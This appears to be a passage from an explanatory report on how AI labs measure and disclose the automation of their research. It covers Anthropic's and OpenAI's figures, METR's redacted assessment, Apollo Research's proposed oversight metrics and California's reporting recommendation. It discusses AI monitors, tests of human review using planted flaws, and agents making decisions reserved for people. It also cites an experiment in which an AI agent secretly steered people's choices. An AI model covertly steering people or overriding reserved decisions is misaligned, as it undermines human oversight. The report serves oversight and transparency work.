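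The companies may already be close to using a shared list of tasks. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), OpenAI reports success rates by category using the same taxonomy of tasks, but without automation levels. Anthropic has reported levels, but only as totals. Each company has therefore published part of the data for the table. Matching the rows could still take some work, since Anthropic's tree has 378 specific kinds of task and Epoch AI's list has just over 60.

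Pistillo and colleagues also cite a simpler measure from OpenAI, which reports that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. Other companies could easily calculate this ratio but, like interventions per machine hour, it makes AI look more independent whenever agents do more work, useful or not.

### Ratings from the people who did the work

A small Chinese project took a more open approach. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes how researchers at the Zhongguancun Academy and its partner institute trained a language model with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They directed AI agents throughout, from processing the data to deploying the model. Nine core contributors then rated how autonomously the agents had handled different kinds of task.

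They gave higher ratings to experimentation, monitoring and deployment. Designing the model's architecture and its learning algorithms depended more on human judgment.

These contributors know what they told the agents and what they had to fix, which a judge working from documents may not. But there were only nine of them, and they were rating a workflow that their own team had built and was presenting as an achievement. The team has released the model at several stages of training, along with its code, data recipes and training logs, so outsiders can check much of the technical work. The ratings would be harder to check, because training logs mainly record how the model learned, not which ideas came from people.

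These ratings shouldn't be compared directly with Anthropic's levels or OpenAI's success rates. It is safer to compare how tasks rank within each organisation, because that doesn't require a shared scale. Monitoring ranks near the top for both OpenAI and the ZGCM Team. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. All three accounts are at least consistent with the view that AI has taken over more of the work of carrying out research than of directing it.

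### Lines of research that an average can hide

Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They object to figures such as 26% mainly because a company-wide share can hide lines of research in which AI leads every task.

Suppose a company has ten equally large lines of research. If AI leads 26% of the tasks in every line, the company would report 26%, and people would remain closely involved in all ten. The company would also report 26% if AI led every task in one line and about 18% of the tasks in the other nine, although people would then only supervise the work in that one line.

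One of Anthropic's projects comes close to such a line. In April 2026 the company described a test in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Two months earlier, Claude had led less than 1% of Anthropic's R&D, and a reader of that figure would hardly have expected a project like this.

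Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies report an automation level for each kind of task and flag every line of research in which AI leads all of them. They add several measures of whether people still make real decisions:

| Subject | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Freedom to choose research | How much computing power agents can spend on experiments without approval, and which training runs and tests they can use |
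| Reserved decisions | A list of decisions that only people may make, and any that an agent made anyway |
| Quality of approvals | How often people reject flawed proposals that testers planted |
| Quality of review | How many planted flaws get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers |
| Speed of review | The time from an agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a human review, and from the review to a fix |

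The test of approvals would show whether people check what they approve, which a logged approval can't. Pistillo and colleagues cite an experiment in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Some of those options may have been good choices anyway, so a planted proposal with a known flaw is a better test. Airport security tests screeners this way by projecting images of fake weapons onto their X-ray displays. However, reviewers who suspect a test may pay more attention than usual.

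The measures of review would also quantify "supervise" in the definition of AL4. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag around 100,000 agent transcripts a week for a closer look, and a human reviews about 50 of these. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review roughly 0.0001% of agent activity or less. This percentage covers only the company's safety monitoring and excludes researchers reading their own agents' work. A report on human involvement would need figures for both.

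### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has tried to check some of Anthropic's claims about automation, starting with a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. In its May review, METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

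METR then got much closer access to Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

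METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
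| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, without AI's contribution Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up.

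This estimate doesn't confirm or refute the 26%, because a rate of progress is a third kind of figure. Suppose the work Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now takes none, and nothing else changes. The researchers would need 74% of the time they needed before, so they would work at most 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would require something more, such as substantial help with the tasks on which Claude only collaborates. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up research.

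Readers can't follow most of METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

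The redactions are a serious limitation because, as METR points out, much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations, and other experts who might read it differently can't see it. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, which is more than they can learn from most company announcements.

The assessment also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that no outsider could have found alone. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible.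 METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording may have mattered for Anthropic's safety commitments. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. So even a company that sells AI can have a reason to report slightly less automation than it has.

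### California's recommendation

All of these reports are voluntary so far. In a report to the governor dated 16 November 2026, the California Government Operations Agency recommended making similar reporting on automation levels mandatory, according to Pistillo and colleagues. California law already requires frontier AI companies to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, so the new figures could go into those documents.

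Both companies have argued for more openness in general. Anthropic says the public needs more information about the pace of AI development. It plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as the share of work that Claude leads. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside AI companies, and that openness about specific risks and safeguards isn't enough. Neither company commits in these statements to a legal duty or to using the same measures as a competitor.

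If California required only a company-wide share, the figures would have all the weaknesses of the 26% figure. Each company could choose its own judge, weights and boundary between AL3 and AL4. The state has already had to abandon its mandatory count of human takeovers of self-driving cars after finding that it gave little insight into safety. A better rule would require the full table for each kind of task and let an outside assessor regrade a random sample of tasks.

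Companies would probably object that this much detail could help their competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that companies could report the figures confidentially to the government, whether or not they also publish them. Regulators could then compare companies row by row, while the public might see only the totals and a list of the research lines in which AI leads every task.
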